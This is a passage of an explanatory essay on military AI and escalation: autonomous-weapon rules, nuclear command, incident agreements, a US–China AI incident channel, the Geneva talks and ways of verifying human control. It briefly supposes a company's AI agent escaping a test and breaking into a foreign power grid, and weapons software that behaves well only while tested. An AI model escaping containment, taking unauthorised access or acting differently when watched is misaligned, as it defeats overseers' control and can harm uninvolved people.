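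AI could speed up the weakening of these rules by making it easier to break them repeatedly. But rules with little connection to AI have been weakening at the same time, which is a strong reason to look for a deeper cause. Russia breached the ban on conquest when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2019 the United States and Russia abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each accusing the other of breaking it. Competition between great powers would probably have put pressure on the rules of war even without machine learning.

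#### Attacking leaders

Killing an enemy's leader requires knowing where that person will be. Software can help analysts combine intercepted calls, camera footage and travel records, which makes it possible to attack at shorter notice. If the killing succeeds and the attacker faces few consequences, other governments may consider doing the same, and leaders everywhere will take more precautions.

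The killing of Iran's supreme leader in February 2026 is the most striking recent example. A month earlier, the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that American forces used Claude in that operation, but the reports do not establish that Claude made much difference.

The wish to remove foreign leaders is much older than military AI. The CIA plotted to kill Fidel Castro in the 1960s. American aircraft bombed Muammar Gaddafi's compound in 1986, and the United States opened the 2003 war in Iraq with an attempt to kill Saddam Hussein. All of these attempts failed. Because the willingness to kill foreign leaders already existed, better intelligence, some of it from AI, may have weakened the norm against killing them mainly by making success more likely.

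#### Protecting civilians

Hehir argues that the rule of proportionality works badly when software enables a very large number of attacks, because commanders apply it to one strike at a time. If a strike expected to kill ten civilians can be lawful, 1,000 such strikes in a day could kill 10,000 civilians without any commander breaking the rule. If this continued, governments may come to regard death tolls of this size as normal.

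The wars in Gaza and Iran have shown how many targets an army can now attack, but earlier air forces killed on this scale without software. In March 1945, American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. States wrote the ban on excessive civilian harm into a treaty only in 1977, decades after such bombing, so more destructive technology does not always weaken the rules. Political choices can also weaken them directly, as when Hegseth's department cut the staff who worked on civilian protection.

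War on the Rocks argues that restraint serves democracies' own interests, even apart from any sympathy for enemy civilians, because accepting limits on force is part of how they hold alliances together and keep public support. If so, a military that gives up careful review to match a rival's pace may lose allies. The argument is plausible, but commanders can measure the minutes saved and have no comparable way to measure an ally's trust.

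#### Assigning responsibility

When software proposes a target that an analyst passes on and an officer approves, the analyst and the officer can each blame the other or the software, and poor records make it easier to do so. If nobody is punished or even identified, the next officer has less reason to be careful, and other armies have less reason to keep records.

According to Hehir, when people pressed the Pentagon about civilian deaths from reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without that information, nobody can establish whether the software contributed to the deaths.

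But armies also avoid accountability when the record is clear. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. War on the Rocks cites the review that followed as an example of how armies learn, because investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, but the Pentagon then decided not to punish anyone.

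## Measures to slow escalation

Punishing an officer for a mistaken strike comes too late for the people it killed. Other measures are meant to prevent the mistake, or to give governments time to recognise it before they retaliate.

### Checks before a strike

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which revised the 2012 directive. It mostly sets out a procedure in which senior officials have to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and engineers have to test them. Lawfare, a site on national security law, says many people inside and outside the Pentagon wrongly believe that the directive bans certain weapons. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, describes rules meant to ensure that the weapons work as intended, stay within a limited area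 and allow someone to end the attack.

In an incident, the operator's ability to intervene matters most. An operator who sees a drone circling the wrong village can call it off, provided the radio link works. If jamming has cut the link, the drone has to stop by itself when it reaches its time limit or leaves its assigned area.

According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require senior review for supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. This exemption could cover a drone boat that shoots back at another drone boat, and such a weapon might start a flash war.

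The directive may also change soon, if it hasn't already. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. Gallego feared that a rushed rewrite would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Congress could make the rules harder to change by writing them into law. A Senate committee has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

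Other documents suggest that the Pentagon is leaning toward less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine foresees moving from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a change from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

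#### A minimum time for review

The directive doesn't say how long an officer must spend on a target. A headquarters could set a minimum by having the software lock the "approve" button for ten minutes after an officer opens a file. For 1,000 targets a day, the reviews would take:

1,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 167 hours

That is the work of 14 officers on 12-hour shifts, a small cost for a force that flies hundreds of aircraft.

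An officer could open the file and do something else for ten minutes before approving the strike, so the lock would work better if headquarters also tested officers by adding false targets to the queue. The rule would also need an exception for cases where soldiers are under fire or a missile launcher is about to move. Hurried commanders might declare every case urgent, but recording how often they used the exception would at least expose this.

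The Pentagon is currently more inclined to set maximum times than minimum ones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September order on weapons that shoot down drones, under which lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. These reviews cover types of weapon rather than individual strikes, and defending a base against drones is urgent, but having to justify every refusal gives officials a reason to approve requests.

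#### Limits on area, time and target

An autonomous weapon that searches a larger area for longer will come across more things it could mistake for a target. To use invented figures, suppose a drone hunting tanks comes across one tractor for every two square kilometres it searches for an hour, and mistakes 1% of tractors for tanks.

| Search | Tractors it meets on average | Chance of mistaking at least one for a tank |
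|---|---|---|
| 4 square km for 15 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 square km for 4 hours | 200 | about 87% |

The second figure assumes that the drone doesn't find a real tank first. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so commanders can greatly reduce the risk without better software.

Limits on a drone's search area and targets also fail in predictable ways. If an enemy jams or fakes satellite navigation signals, the drone may search an area of the permitted size but in the wrong place. Limits on targets also depend on what the drone's owner permits. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was already tightly restricted to looking for one kind of object at one gas station, a place full of civilians.

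### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that people should control the decision itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this much more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which includes the networks that carry warnings and orders. But the White House's summary at the time mentioned only the decision to use the weapons.

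In a false alarm like the one of June 1980, either promise would stop a program from launching missiles by itself, but a president who believed a wrong assessment could still order a launch. The 2022 wording comes closer to preventing this because it covers "informing" the decision, but an officer who reads the software's conclusion aloud to the president arguably counts as human involvement. A stronger promise would require confirmation from a sensor whose data had not passed through the same software.

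Russia has made neither promise. Horowitz suggests that countries could go further and agree to keep a human in the loop for every nuclear launch, which would rule out automatic "dead hand" systems. He expects countries that doubt their ability to retaliate to be less willing to sign. The countries most likely to join would therefore be those least tempted to automate. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international expert body, has proposed making limits on AI in nuclear command legally binding, but a treaty would face the same reluctance.

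Forces that can survive an attack may reassure a nervous government more than a promise would, because they make it safer to wait. States can also agree not to attack certain targets. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. Other rivals could make similar agreements to protect early-warning satellites and nuclear command posts. Such an agreement would be hard to keep in a war if the satellites also helped the enemy shoot down conventional missiles.

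### When unmanned forces meet

In the earlier example, a drone boat mistakes a wave for a missile and fires, and the two navies' software takes over. A hotline would let one government tell the other that the first shot was an error. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet leaders that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that they would not expect an attack on their allies.

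A five-minute battle would be over before a hotline could stop it, but a call could still prevent the next one if the other side answers. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours unable to reach anyone senior in Beijing. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

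A government can also fail to pass a warning on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the operators. Boris Yeltsin reportedly activated his nuclear briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea.

#### An agreement on autonomous incidents

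The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing and sometimes colliding with each other. It banned simulated attacks, introduced signals for announcing manoeuvres and brought officers from both navies together every year to discuss what had gone wrong. It did not limit how many ships either side could have. Horowitz credits it with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict.

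He proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement along the same lines, mainly to share information about military systems that use machine learning. Navies could, for example, tell each other where they were testing armed drone boats and keep them 20 km away from the other side's ships. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would take 67 seconds to cross that distance. If a boat fired by mistake, officers who already knew each other could compare accounts in an established forum.

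Rules written for crewed ships do not fully cover drones. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, in view of the American ship that operated it, and China returned it five days later. Seizing a crewed vessel would have been a far more serious act. States could agree on who may handle a drone and whether its owner may use force to get it back.

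Horowitz thinks the agreement would work best in peacetime. In a crisis, a navy might not want to say where its drones were. It is also hard to prove that a software failure was an accident, so other governments might not believe a government that claimed one. Sharing information could also help an opponent defeat the weapons or make its own more reliable. Horowitz would therefore start with technology that makes weapons safer without making them more effective, as coded locks on nuclear weapons do, but he admits that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be.

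#### Pauses

To copy the stock market's pauses, each navy would have to build a pause into its own software. Both sides could announce that their unmanned boats will stop returning fire after one minute and wait for a person to decide. In the example where each response is 1.2 times as large as the last, the exchange would stop when responses had reached about three times the size of the first shot, instead of growing for five minutes. Announcing the rule matters because the other side could otherwise mistake the silence for a collapse and press its attack.

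An enemy could also exploit the rule by firing for a minute and then attacking boats that had stopped shooting back. The navy could keep its interceptors running during the pause, since they would not set off a new response. It could also end the pause automatically if the attack became very large, but then a large enough sensor error would end it too, when people most needed the time.

### The American–Chinese incident channel

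The United States and China have been trying to set up a channel for AI emergencies since 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

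The idea returned in 2026, after Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed the American and Chinese governments. On 20 September the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but it ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

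US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US and China were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

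Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to deal with cyber incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an alert when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

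Such a channel could prevent a crisis. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, would give Beijing a reason to wait. But the company would first have to tell Washington, and Triolo points out that both countries would need rules requiring companies to report such incidents. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before it triggers a warning. Officials will learn to ignore the alerts if the threshold is too low, and warnings will come too late if it is too high.

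It is less clear that the channel would help in a clash between two fleets of drone boats. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, but none of the examples in VOA's report is a clash between military drones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows for now.

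### What governments agreed in Geneva

A treaty is the slowest measure to put in place. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

At the convention's 2021 review conference, the United States, Russia, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed discussing a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support.

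The next review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. A month earlier, in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. A vote there carries political weight but can't oblige anyone to negotiate.

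The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

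Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the weapons are unpredictable and that a machine should never decide who dies. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Opponents include countries that are developing such weapons and do not want limits on them, but they also object on principle. American governments have long maintained that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Russia has also said that existing law is enough.

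Even the treaty the Red Cross wants might not do much to slow escalation between great powers. It would restrict a drone boat that fires only at other drone boats, but probably not ban it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave out most decision-support systems, including software that finds missile launchers. Limits on how long and over what area autonomous weapons operate could help in a crisis at sea, but only if the countries with the largest navies accepted them.

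Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single country can block the text. Governments did this for the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and five countries near Russia, including Poland and Finland, have recently left the mine treaty because they fear an attack. Such a treaty could still make autonomous weapons less acceptable and discourage companies from selling them.

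### Voluntary declarations

Voluntary principles are easier to agree on. The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and Horowitz, who was a Pentagon official at the time, counts 60 endorsing countries. They agree, among other things, to test their systems, train their users and keep the ability to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration. An early draft also called for human control of nuclear weapons, but the final text does not.

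A series of summits on responsible military AI has addressed similar issues. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China supported a general call for responsible use. In Seoul the next year, 61 countries, but not China, endorsed a more detailed document that mentioned human control of nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

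These declarations can still be useful. A small navy that buys an autonomous weapon might not know what tests to ask for, and a declaration gives an endorsing government a list to start from. But no inspectors check compliance, and even a willing government can have trouble following its own principles.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed the officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. Most of the projects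 had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

### Checking a promise about software

A foreign inspector has little hope of finding out whether someone will monitor a system if the Pentagon's own project leaders can't say. Earlier arms control relied on things that inspectors could count. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and checked how many warheads a missile carried. An inspector who boards a drone boat can count its missiles, but can't see whether the boat needs a person's approval to fire them.

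Inspecting a weapon's software would help only briefly, because the owner could install a different version after the inspectors left. Few governments would show a rival the code of a working weapon, because the rival could look for ways to defeat the weapon. Even the complete code of a neural network may not reveal how the system will behave.

Human control also depends on how closely people review targets before approving them. One officer may study a target for half an hour while another approves it in 20 seconds, using the same software under the same written rules. Both would pass an inspection that checked only whether a person had to approve the target.

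#### Logs

One measure is to record each attack so that others can check the record later. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to do this without immediately revealing military secrets. The weapon's computer would save the sensor data, the officer's commands and the time of each. A program would then calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter of the record. The military would give only the hash to an international body. If a dispute arose later, the military would hand over the record, and the body could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had edited it.

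After the clash between the drone boats, such a log could show that the first boat had misidentified a wave as a missile. That would be much better evidence of an accident than a minister's assurance.

Inspectors could also check a random sample. If 5% of a navy's attacks had gone ahead without the required human approval, 45 randomly chosen logs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them:

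1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

If only 1% had, inspectors would need about 230 logs. The calculation assumes that the navy has submitted a hash for every attack, but the navy could leave some out or fake the data before calculating the hash. Because the evidence comes afterwards, it can calm a crisis or expose cheating, but it can't reassure an admiral who has to decide immediately.

#### Test exchanges

Rivals could also watch tests of each other's systems. Observers might choose 300 simulated encounters at the last minute, including some with breaking waves or fishing boats, and see whether the drone boats fired. If none fired, the observers could be about 95% confident that the boats would fire by mistake in fewer than 1% of similar encounters.

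The boats might still behave differently in a war. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. A navy could do the same, or switch its boats to a wartime setting. The observers would also learn which tricks work against the boats, and Horowitz thinks this kind of disclosure will make governments cautious. Test exchanges are therefore better at revealing honest mistakes, which both sides want to fix, than at detecting deliberate cheating.

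Governments could avoid part of the problem by limiting what can be observed. They could agree not to put long-range missiles on unmanned boats, or to keep armed unmanned boats out of a disputed strait, and they could check much of this with satellites and patrol aircraft. A boat with short-range weapons could still start a fight by mistake, but it couldn't spread the fighting to distant targets.

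#### Restraint without a deal

A government doesn't always need to verify what its rival does. If its own automated weapons might attack by mistake, it has a reason to require human approval even if the rival does not. A navy acting alone can also make an exchange of attacks die down by answering each attack with a smaller one.

In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced, without waiting for a treaty, that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and bases abroad and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. Neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises, but the two sides withdrew thousands of weapons much faster than they could have through negotiations.

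The conditions were unusually good because the Cold War was ending and both countries had far more short-range nuclear weapons than they needed. Today neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it has too much military AI. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". By that reasoning, a rival's progress would be a reason to give up restraint even if the rival had kept people in control but could not prove it.
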